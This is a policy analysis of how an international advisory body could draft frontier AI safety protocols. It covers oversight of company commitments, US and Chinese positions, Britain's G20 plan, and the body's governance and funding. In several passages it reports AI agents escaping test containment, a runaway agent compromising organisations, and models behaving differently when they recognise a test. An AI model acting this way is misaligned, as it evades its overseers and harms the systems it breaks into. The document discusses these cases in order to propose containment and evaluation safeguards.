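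| Admit independent evaluators | Whether evaluators confirm that they had access, and for how long | What the company withheld from them |
| Limit internal use | Only what the company or its staff disclose | Records of who used the model, when and for what |
| Protect the weights | Published policies and certificates | Whether the defences withstand a real attack |
| Pause at a threshold | Whether the company released the model | Whether the company believed the model had crossed the threshold |

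Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a document but kept the same web address or version number. Two of the changes were significant. Outsiders therefore need to save dated copies, and an advisory body could keep a public archive of them.

Only an independent reviewer with access to a company's internal information can fill in the last column. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were safe. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides which models are highly capable. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request a review.

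Reviewers under this policy would see almost the whole report and could publish their criticisms. A protocol could copy these good terms and require a review for every frontier model. It could also let the reviewers choose which records to inspect, because they would learn much less from ten test logs selected by the company than from ten they picked at random.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

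Companies choose which commitments to sign, so signatories may already be doing most of what the commitments require. Suppose 80% of signatories let independent evaluators test their models, up from 75% before they signed, while the share among other developers stayed at 30%. Comparing the two groups after signing would suggest that the commitment made a difference of 50 percentage points, but the real effect would be closer to five.

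The White House study shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, and the other companies 41%. The Forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments, which may have helped, but its members are also large companies with more staff to do the work and write about it. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did.

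No study has a comparison group of similar companies that were never asked to sign a commitment. Companies that refused are a poor substitute, because whatever made them refuse may also affect how they treat safety. Refusers may also copy the signatories' methods, which would hide a real benefit.

An advisory body could collect better evidence by asking developers about their practices before it recommends a protocol, then asking the same questions a year later of both those that adopted it and those that did not. If companies adopted the protocol at different times, those that had not yet adopted it could serve as a comparison for those that had. Because there are so few frontier developers, this approach would still probably detect only large effects.

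## Would the United States, China and other countries take part?

Almost every developer that could adopt a frontier safety protocol is American or Chinese, so an advisory body would have far more influence if both governments supported it. Neither has offered to join a body that drafts protocols. China has endorsed most of the general texts on AI, while the United States has been much more reluctant since its government changed in January 2025.

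| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, July 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| Members of the UN Scientific Panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
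| Paris declaration on frontier safety, November 2026 | Attended the meeting but did not sign | Did not sign |

A government's signature on one of these texts is weak evidence of what it would accept in a protocol, because none of the texts required developers to hand over a model. China also did not join the ministers who promised in Seoul in 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds, a commitment more demanding than most of the texts China supported.

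### Why the United States objects

The United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel without a vote in August 2025, but six months later it voted against the list of the panel's 40 members. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no position.

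The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. Her objection is unfair to the Panel, which is not allowed to prescribe anything, but it is more serious for a body that drafts protocols. Such a body could not bind American companies itself, but the EU could copy its drafts into rules that do. Despite the vote, two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the Panel in a personal capacity.

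The American government took the same position in the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs this year. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that just before ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official set out the American request that members create no new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

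The ministers' statement came out the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
- technology for opportunity and prosperity
- technical training
- intellectual property
- "AI for standards and standards for AI"
- industrial investment and supply chains

Safety is not among the headings. In the accompanying "Carolina Principles", the ministers ask countries to invest in research, help bring it to market and enable "trusted" adoption. But the heading on standards may be useful to an advisory body, because the United States has already agreed that AI standards are a proper subject for the G20.

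President Trump's own reasons are mostly about competition. In September he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that he could manage the dangers himself, through his leadership and his power to regulate, according to *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Trump then told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026) reported that he had again rejected global regulation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration also accused China of trying to shape standards in international bodies.

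American officials do cooperate when the work is technical or the partners are few. They belong to the international testing network and agreed with China on the incident channel. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris meeting. The administration reviews frontier models before release, under an arrangement that Welch calls only nominally voluntary. The US government may therefore hold some of the best official evidence about frontier models, even though it is the government most opposed to international oversight. Persuading it to send testers to a joint exercise would probably be easier than persuading it to accept a new institution.

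### What China supports, and what it has tested at home

China set out its basic position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative calls on developers to always keep AI under human control, and it calls for testing based on the level of risk and a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain. This opposition is partly a complaint about American limits on the sale of advanced chips, so when Chinese officials ask for cooperation, they often mean access to technology as well as safety.

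In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it was meant to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards, which is a much wider remit than frontier safety. It could attract countries that want computing power and training, but an American or European government may suspect that China would have too much influence over the standards.

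China's strongest statement on human control came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision. For frontier models in general, "human control" remains a principle with no test for whether it has been met, and it does not specify who must be able to stop an agent or how quickly.

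Chinese domestic rules are more specific, though mainly about other risks. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required companies to label AI-generated content. That month the national standards committee also revised its AI Safety Governance Framework and added the prevention of loss of control to its principles. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments similar to many of the Seoul ones, such as testing by teams of attackers. Drafters could therefore build on existing Chinese wording for several parts of a protocol.

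It is less certain that the Chinese government would let foreigners check whether Chinese companies follow a protocol. Stanciuc lists the ten companies that first signed the Paris declaration, and none is Chinese. But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text, so Chinese companies do not always wait for their government to sign.

China's interests may also be changing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% early in the year. A country that is far behind has good reason to see limits on capability as a way to keep it there, but once it has nearly caught up, it also has accidents of its own to prevent. Welch notes that a model from the Chinese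 developer Moonshot went outside the scope of a safety evaluation this year. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and he asked for joint efforts to prevent misuse of AI.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after its leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed because it is close to the United States and the EU and works with China, India and Brazil.

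On 30 November he gave the plan a name. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) announces that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, based on four guardrails:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
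4. AI serves purposes like science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Liam Byrne questioned Burnham at a parliamentary hearing and published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham said at the hearing that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language". He also suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

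The first guardrail is close to what China has endorsed since 2023. The third is much harder for either China or the United States to accept, because it requires giving outsiders access to unreleased models. If the Compact follows the usual course of such negotiations, negotiators will keep the first almost unchanged and weaken the third with a qualifier such as "as appropriate". Drafters could guard against that by negotiating a short annex on access at the same time as the principles.

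Britain's first task in the G20 will be to reach agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. This is sensible because technical standards fit the heading the Americans have already accepted. According to the same analysis, there are disagreements inside the British government and the timetable is tight.

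The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules without legal power to impose them, is a precedent for what Burnham wants. G20 leaders created it in London in April 2009, only after the financial crisis had hurt every member, and the United States supported it. AI has so far caused alarming accidents but no comparable crisis, and the American government opposes new institutions.

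Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. Waiting could spare companies two sets of rules, but it has also weakened Britain's position, because Britain is asking other countries to accept independent checks when it cannot yet compel a developer at home to share a model. If every government waits for a global agreement, none will have tried the rules that the agreement is supposed to contain.

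### What Europe and the middle powers could do alone

The EU has less need to wait, because it already has binding duties and fines. It has an interest in other countries using compatible tests, so that its companies do not face stricter rules than companies elsewhere. It also wants to depend less on foreign models. On 2 December the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI, and published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). The two aims can conflict, because a government that funds a domestic developer may become less keen on a test that would delay that developer's models.

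Canada, Japan and the Nordic countries have few or no frontier developers, but they have regulators, research institutes and valuable markets. Without the United States or China, they could share evaluators, accept one another's test results and write the same conditions into public contracts. They could also collect incident reports from victims. Organisations that a runaway agent breaks into have their own logs, and Welch's list of this year's cases includes three organisations compromised by Anthropic's models. If victims in 20 countries filed reports in the same format, an advisory body could notice patterns without needing information from developers or their governments. It would still miss incidents confined to a developer's own computers.

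### What developing countries want

The practical demands are for computing power, trained people and a real part in drafting. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said after the February vote that the Panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, but scientific reports alone can't make that possible. The UN's trade and development agency reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American or Chinese, carry out 40% of the world's corporate research and development. A ministry with two AI specialists also cannot respond to a 200-page draft in six weeks, which would be ample time for a large developer's legal team.

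Europe, broadly defined to include Russia and Turkey, has about a tenth of the world's people but 12 of the Panel's 40 members, by Euronews' count. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. Giving poorer countries more seats would not change much without funding, because they may be unable to spare the experts. The Codex food commission has a trust fund that helps developing countries prepare for and take part in its meetings, and an AI body could set up a similar one.

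Many governments also fear that safety rules will preserve the lead that a few countries already have. The best-known example of such an arrangement is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. If an AI agreement stopped development at today's level, American and Chinese companies would keep the strongest models, and newcomers would need permission to build models nearly as capable.

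Even a modest protocol can have this effect. Suppose a developer restricts a model with strong hacking skills to vetted security teams, most of them in rich countries. Open models catch up within months, so attackers everywhere will soon have similar tools. By then a bank in London will have repaired its software, but a hospital in Nairobi may never have had the chance. The protocol could reserve part of the restricted access for defenders in poorer countries and pay for the staff to use it.

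Those countries still have reason to accept safety rules, since they often have the fewest people to repair the damage after an attack. An AI body could offer them a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their restraint. The body could provide evaluator training, tests in local languages and computing time to countries that adopt its incident reports and release rules. The offer would need a budget, because developing countries have heard many unfunded promises about technology.

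The choice of forum also affects who can take part. The G20 includes the African Union and large developing economies, but most poor countries have no seat of their own, and the host has considerable control over who attends. In November 2025, for example, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. A compact drafted in the G20 would have more legitimacy if the UN's Global Dialogue could comment on it before leaders signed.

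### Is a body without the two largest developers pointless?

The case for including the United States and China is that their companies train the most capable models, and some of the worst accidents could happen inside those companies before any foreign customer is involved. A coalition of other countries could not inspect the companies' laboratories. If the coalition slowed only American developers, customers might turn to Chinese models, and each large power would cite the other's absence as a reason to stay away.

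Supporters of a coalition counter that control over market access would give it influence. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the EU's version of this influence the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere. She expects this to happen only when the company cannot easily separate that market from the rest.

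To see why that condition matters, suppose a new model would earn $3 billion in profit over a year, or $250 million a month, before a newer one replaces it. A coalition with a fifth of the market requires a test that costs $10 million and delays release by a month, so the developer also loses $250 million in profit.

| Rule | Cost of complying | Loss from leaving the coalition's market |
|---|---|---|
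| Test before release in the coalition | $10 million + $50 million = $60 million | $600 million |
| Test before release anywhere | $10 million + $250 million = $260 million | $600 million |

The developer would comply with either rule, but under the first it would release the model elsewhere a month earlier, untested, and an agent that escaped there could cross borders. The second rule protects everyone, and the coalition would need only about 9% of the market (260 / 3,000) to make compliance worthwhile. If losing customers to rivals during the wait doubled the cost of the delay, the coalition would need 17%.

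Some companies have changed their products to satisfy European regulators, while others have withheld them. Italy's privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT in the country at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. Meeting Italy's demands cost OpenAI little, whereas Meta gave its models away and so had little direct European revenue to lose. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which makes them harder to influence by restricting sales, and people can download the models from a country that has no such rules.

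Governments may retaliate as well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A coalition member would have to weigh the benefit of a safety test against the damage to its car or drug exports, and the other members would have to be ready to support that country. The second rule in the table would be especially provocative because it would let foreign governments delay a release inside the United States.

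Market access therefore gives a coalition some real influence over commercial releases, but very little over internal use or a race to build self-improving systems. Influencing those would require the participation of the United States or China, and probably both. A coalition could still prepare the tests and run them for a few years, so that a working procedure exists if either country changes its position. US policy since 2023 shows that such changes can happen quickly, in either direction.

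### What rivals could share without revealing secrets

In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. They could explain the purpose and the principle while keeping the designs secret.

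Some frontier protocols can be divided in the same way. In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They found shared protocols and verification methods to be among the more suitable areas for cooperation.

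| Subject | What rivals could share | What they would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and severity levels | Everything | Nothing |
| Containment of agents during tests | Rules on internet access, live monitoring and emergency stops | Network plans and the flaws that agents used to escape |
| Models that recognise tests | Methods of measurement and harmless sample tasks | The tasks in use |
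| Loss of control | Test designs and results on public models | Unreleased models and full logs |
| Biological and cyber abilities | The format of a report and its margin of error | Questions, attack methods and most detailed results |
| Protection of weights | General security goals | The actual defences |

Containment is probably the best topic to start with, because companies in both countries have had containment failures and neither country gains from the other's. At a Brookings Institution event reported by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on building test environments that reliably contain a model, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Protecting model weights is the least suitable first topic, because each government is among the attackers that the other country's developers most need to keep out.

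James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such a negotiation needs. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents already public, before anyone negotiates a duty to disclose.

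In a joint exercise, American and Chinese laboratories could each test one open American model and one open Chinese model under a common protocol, then exchange scores and the logs of harmless tasks. This would reveal nothing about either side's unreleased models. It would reveal something about how each side tests, so both should leave out their most sensitive methods. Chan thinks official approval from Beijing matters a great deal for such exchanges, even if they are limited at first. An advisory body could write the protocol and offer a neutral place to compare the results, and neither government would have to join the body to take part in the exercise.

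## How should the body be set up?

A single joint exercise needs little more than a written procedure and a neutral venue, but a body that drafts protocols every year also needs members, staff, money and rules about who may see what. The UN's Scientific Panel is the best example because governments have already negotiated its rules. Those rules suit a group that reviews research, but a group that wrote protocols for developers would need to change or complete several of them.

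### The UN Panel's rules and their gaps

The UN General Assembly set out the rules in a four-page resolution. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the first 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

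| Rule in the resolution | What it gains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. | They need not take instructions from their governments. | Whether they can serve again |
| At most two members share a nationality or an affiliation. | No single country or company can dominate. | How many members may come from one industry |
| Membership has "balanced geographic representation". | Poorer countries take part. | How many seats each region gets |
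| One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. | Neither group of countries leads alone. | What happens if the co-chairs disagree |
| The Panel sets up working groups as needed and may consult outside experts informally. | It can add expertise quickly. | Whether the public learns whom it consulted |
| Members disclose their interests when nominated and throughout their term. | Conflicts come to light early. | Who checks the disclosures, and when a member must stand aside |
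| The Panel issues one report a year, with thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. | It can respond to events. | How many members must approve a brief |

The terms of all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Panel could therefore lose all its experienced members on the same day. A new body could avoid this by appointing a third of its first members for one year, a third for two and a third for three, so that only a third would leave at a time.

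The United Nations added the phrase about regional balance late, in its draft of 24 June 2025. The opening clause of the second draft (United Nations, 2025) did not mention geography. The resulting membership, listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, includes two members from the United States and two from Germany, although the United States has far more frontier developers, and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis.

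Many of the gaps in the resolution are deliberate. Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The resolution does not specify who writes the rules of procedure. In the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, all member states decide these rules at a joint meeting.

### Separating assessment from recommendation

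An assessment might find that a model helps novices make a pathogen. A recommendation also depends on how much people value the model's benefits and who would be worse off if it were restricted. If the same group writes both the assessment and the recommendation, opponents of the recommendation have a reason to attack the evidence, and members who want a strict rule may be tempted to overstate the danger.

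United Nations University (2025) advises scientific panels to make their findings directly applicable to decisions but to avoid prescribing policy. Doing both is hard. For example, most readers will take the finding "Agents with internet access have broken out of tests" as advice to disconnect the agents.

The two tasks could be given to different groups, as in radiation protection. A UN scientific committee estimates doses and their effects, the ICRP recommends limits, and the IAEA turns them into standards. Food safety has a similar division, so when governments refused to set hormone limits in 1991, it was clear that they had gone against Codex's scientific advisers. In a single group, the advisers would have been under pressure to find a risk.

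*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) proposes the same split for AI. A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous a type of system is, and a political council would decide how much danger to accept. But the paper also proposes that regulators rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree. If reasonable estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the council would act on 1 in 100. The scientists who decide which estimates count as reasonable would therefore be making much of the political decision.

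Separation also takes time, and drafters may misread the evidence. To reduce that risk, drafters could cite an assessed finding for each requirement. The assessors could then publish a correction if the draft misstated the finding, without commenting on whether the requirement was worthwhile. Separation is probably still the best arrangement for frontier AI, because the UN Panel could remain non-prescriptive while another group wrote the protocols.

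That group would need a clearer scope than the Panel's. The Panel excludes military AI, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves the status of dual-use technology unclear. A protocol could cover everything a commercial developer does before release, whether its later customers are civilian or military.

### Experts, delegates and dissent

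Government delegates know what their ministries will accept and can help carry it out, while independent experts can write things that governments dislike. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, when states negotiated the UN Panel, the bloc of developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and richer countries strongly opposed any such channel.

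*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests broad geographic representation in the main decision-making body and mostly scientists in the working groups. It warns that broad representation may make a meaningful consensus harder to reach, because research on advanced AI is less settled than climate science and so gives experts less protection from politics.

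The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that experts draft the yearly report and that a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. A government that objected to a figure could then explain why in a footnote, but it could not remove the figure, the way governments removed figures at the IPCC's Berlin meeting in 2014. The drawback is that a report with 50 of these footnotes would give every reluctant government an objection to quote.

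For the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, an international panel advises a single chair under written procedures. This simpler structure is quicker, but the report's credibility depends heavily on one person.

A body of experts also has to decide how to show disagreement. Suppose 30 of 40 members put the chance of some accident at 10% and the other ten put it at 50%. The average is 20%, which no member believes. The body could publish both estimates and let the minority explain its reasoning in two pages.

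Dissent from a protocol is hard to handle because a laboratory can follow only one procedure at a time. The body would have to adopt the majority's version, but the minority could state what test result would prove that version wrong. Members should also be able to dissent anonymously, since some live under governments that punish criticism.

### Where to put the body and who does the work

| Host | Main advantage | Main cost |
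|---|---|---|
| UN | Every country has a voice. | Changes to the mandate are slow, and the United States objects. |
| OECD | It already has staff who collect reports on AI. | China, India and most poor countries are not members. |
| Network of testing institutes | Its members know how to run the tests. | It has only ten members, which would be judging their own methods. |
| New organisation | Its founders can fit the rules to the task. | Negotiations may take years, and it starts without a reputation. |

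According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, UN bodies also compete with each other for digital mandates and shrinking donations, sometimes by lobbying governments or giving self-serving advice about procedure. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help. They also preferred to draw staff for that work from across the UN system instead of leaving it to the UN's digital office.

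A weak secretariat protects the experts' independence only if they have time to do the writing themselves. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* notes that the Panel's members are unpaid and that experts in poorer countries may already be short of resources. If each of the 40 members gave one day a week, the Panel would have the equivalent of eight full-time people. Paying for that time at $150,000 per full-time post would cost $1.2 million a year, a small price for making sure that members do not need support from a rich university or a technology company.

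### Who pays

The UN General Assembly asked for the Panel's secretariat to come from existing resources. It also invited donations from states, companies, foundations and others, on condition that the donations are public.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* criticises the fact that a body warning about concentrated AI power is supported by three high-income governments and a private fund rooted in technology wealth. Ahmed's (2026) *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" over the Panel's links to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

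A donor can influence the body without asking for anything, because staff who hope for another grant can guess what would annoy the donor and avoid doing it. Publishing the donation lets outsiders see the connection but does not remove it. Limiting each donor's share of the budget helps more. A body with three equal donors loses a third of its budget if one leaves, but with a 10% limit it would lose at most a tenth. The body would then need at least ten donors, which may be difficult to find in the first year.

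A compulsory levy on developers would be more stable, because a company could not threaten to withdraw its money. Governments could collect the levy and pass on the proceeds, since an advisory body cannot collect one itself.

### Capture by companies

Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. No more than two members may share an affiliation, so these four work for at least two companies. Such people know things about frontier models that outsiders do not, but their employers would gain from lenient rules.

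Disclosure is the usual safeguard against conflicts of interest, but its strength varies. Tech Policy Press compares three systems. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosure forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN resolution requires public disclosure of donations but not of members' interests.

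The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) doubts that anyone can manage these conflicts. It argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain indirect influence over regulators. Its criticism concerns the EU's panel, for which the European Commission (2025) sought 60 individually appointed experts. ICCL also warns that companies will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial.

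This concern is reasonable, but excluding everyone who has taken industry money could leave too few people who understand the models. A drafting body could set different rules for different ties:

- Employees and shareholders of AI developers may give evidence and comment on drafts, but may not vote.
- Researchers with a grant from a developer may vote, except on matters that mainly concern that developer.
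- Everyone's interests go into a public database, with the amounts.
- Members may not take a job with a developer for a year after they leave.

Disclosure and recusal rules have limits. A researcher who hopes to work for a developer in three years has nothing to disclose today. Most protocols would also affect the whole industry, so standing aside from decisions about one company would do little good.

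### Capture by governments

Governments can also capture a body of experts. The Inquirer reports that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel and said that authoritarian governments might influence international AI bodies. The Secretary-General could have answered part of this complaint by briefly explaining in public why each member was chosen.

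The rule that members serve in a personal capacity stops governments from formally instructing them, but a government may still control a member's salary, research grant or permission to travel. Minkara notes that some members come from government. Fixed terms help if no state can remove a member early. The body could also publish every government's comments on a draft, with the drafters' replies, so that readers could see which governments had asked to remove a requirement.

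### Confidential company data

A drafting body would probably have to negotiate its own access to developers' secrets, since the UN Panel has no such access to share. Ho and colleagues point out that different work needs different access. Researchers can develop many tests and attack methods using the same access that customers have. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but an older model may be good enough. The body should therefore decide what it needs to know before it asks for access.

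In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield (2024) cites this as a warning in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggests that inspectors of AI data centres look only at randomly chosen chips, to check whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring features.

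An advisory body could let five members without company ties read unpublished test results in a secure room. The other members would have to approve conclusions they could not check. Two pairs of readers could write separate summaries before comparing notes. This would expose careless reading, but not anything a developer had chosen to leave out. The body could also publish a list of its requests and which ones were refused.

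### Advice between yearly reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 as the date of the next annual report. An accident in June 2027 would not be covered in an annual report until almost a year later. The Panel can issue a thematic brief sooner, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in, but briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

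The Oxford proposal would let working groups publish urgent reports as preliminary drafts and make them final after consulting the main expert committee. A drafting body could use the same approach in emergencies. Within 72 hours of an alert, a duty group of five would publish a one-page notice on what had happened, what other developers should check and how certain the group was. The notice would expire after 60 days unless the full membership confirmed it. Some notices would be wrong, so the body should keep a public record of how each one turned out.

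The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing joint emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing funds. An advisory body could only recommend such steps.

### What the larger proposals ask of states

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. The UN Panel already resembles one of them, a commission that builds scientific consensus. A second would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third would provide access to advanced AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research.

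Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a treaty with a binding safety annex, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. Systems with negligible global risk need no common restrictions.
2. Systems with manageable risk need a licence based on common standards.
3. Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in a joint international laboratory.
4. Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards exist.

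Belfield's scheme also has four parts. Countries would regulate frontier models at home, and an International AI Agency would set common safeguards and monitor them. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. The United States and its allies would eventually train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

The World Internet Conference paper proposes a platform centered on the UN, with a mandate from the General Assembly and duties that would expand gradually through international conventions.

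| Proposal | Power it gives the institution | What states would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, Ho and colleagues | It publishes expert assessments. | Their officials keep a distance from the scientists. |
| Standards organisation, Ho and colleagues | It sets standards and may monitor compliance. | Outsiders review their rules, and others may refuse AI from uncertified countries. |
| Research project, Ho and colleagues | It studies safety with large computers and advanced models. | They pay for it, and their developers share model access. |
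| Access partnership, Ho and colleagues | It buys or builds advanced AI and distributes it. | They share powerful technology that others could misuse. |
| Treaty and safety annex, Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A council sets limits and sanctions, and an agency verifies compliance. | They give up the riskiest systems and admit monitors. |
| Agency and chip agreement, Belfield | The agency audits compliance, which decides who may import advanced chips. | They allow audits or lose access to the chips. |
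| UN platform, World Internet Conference | It sets standards and has some oversight authority. | They take on treaty duties and face compliance reviews. |

Belfield's scheme has the strongest incentive, because developers constantly need new chips. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies and leave out China, one of the two countries that matter most. He also admits that his case would be much weaker if developers found ways to make progress with less computing power.

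The World Internet Conference paper includes China's concerns, but it would build the platform partly on the UN's digital office, which governments did not trust even to run the Panel's secretariat. The four-tier treaty would do the most to limit dangerous development, but it depends on the United States and China letting a joint laboratory build systems that they could not build themselves, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

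Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among Ho's co-authors, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference paper, which warns about "regulatory capture". The papers' arguments may still be good, but a drafting body should disclose its contributors' industry ties beside every text it publishes.

The most useful model for an advisory body is a standards organisation that does no monitoring. It could write protocols and help countries apply them, and it could start work without countries first having to accept inspections.

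### An illustration of the first year

The following design is hypothetical. A group of willing governments appoints 15 experts to draft protocols and leaves assessment to the UN Panel. Any country may join the group. Testing institutes lend staff voluntarily, and the experts are paid for half their working time. The budget is $12 million, and no donor gives more than 15% of it, so the group needs at least seven donors. A protocol needs ten votes to pass, and the group publishes any dissent with the text.

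| Months | Protocol | What it settles | Trial before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | First alert after an incident | When a developer sends an alert, who receives it and what it contains | Three developers and five governments hold an unannounced drill. |
| 3–7 | Containment during tests | Internet access, live monitoring, emergency stops and the preservation of logs | Two institutes run harmless agents in each other's test environments and look for ways out. |
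| 5–12 | Independent evaluation before release | The version of the model, the length of access, and what evaluators may publish | Three laboratories test the same open model and compare their logs. |

The alert comes first because it requires little of developers and would show how agents actually escape, which the drafters of the containment protocol need to know. Containment comes before evaluation because independent evaluators also run dangerous tests, as the British institute's accident showed.

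Evaluation before release comes last because it places the greatest burden on developers. It can delay a product and expose secrets, and companies are more likely to agree to it once they have seen how the group handles their incident reports.

This order leaves the strongest safeguard until the end, and a developer could release a dangerous model in month six. The group could reduce that risk by publishing one page of interim terms for evaluators in month five. The terms would give evaluators access to the final model, ten working days to test it and the right to publish a conclusion. The group should also check in month nine whether developers are using the one-page alert. If developers will not send it, the drafters need to find out why before they ask for weeks of access to an unreleased model.
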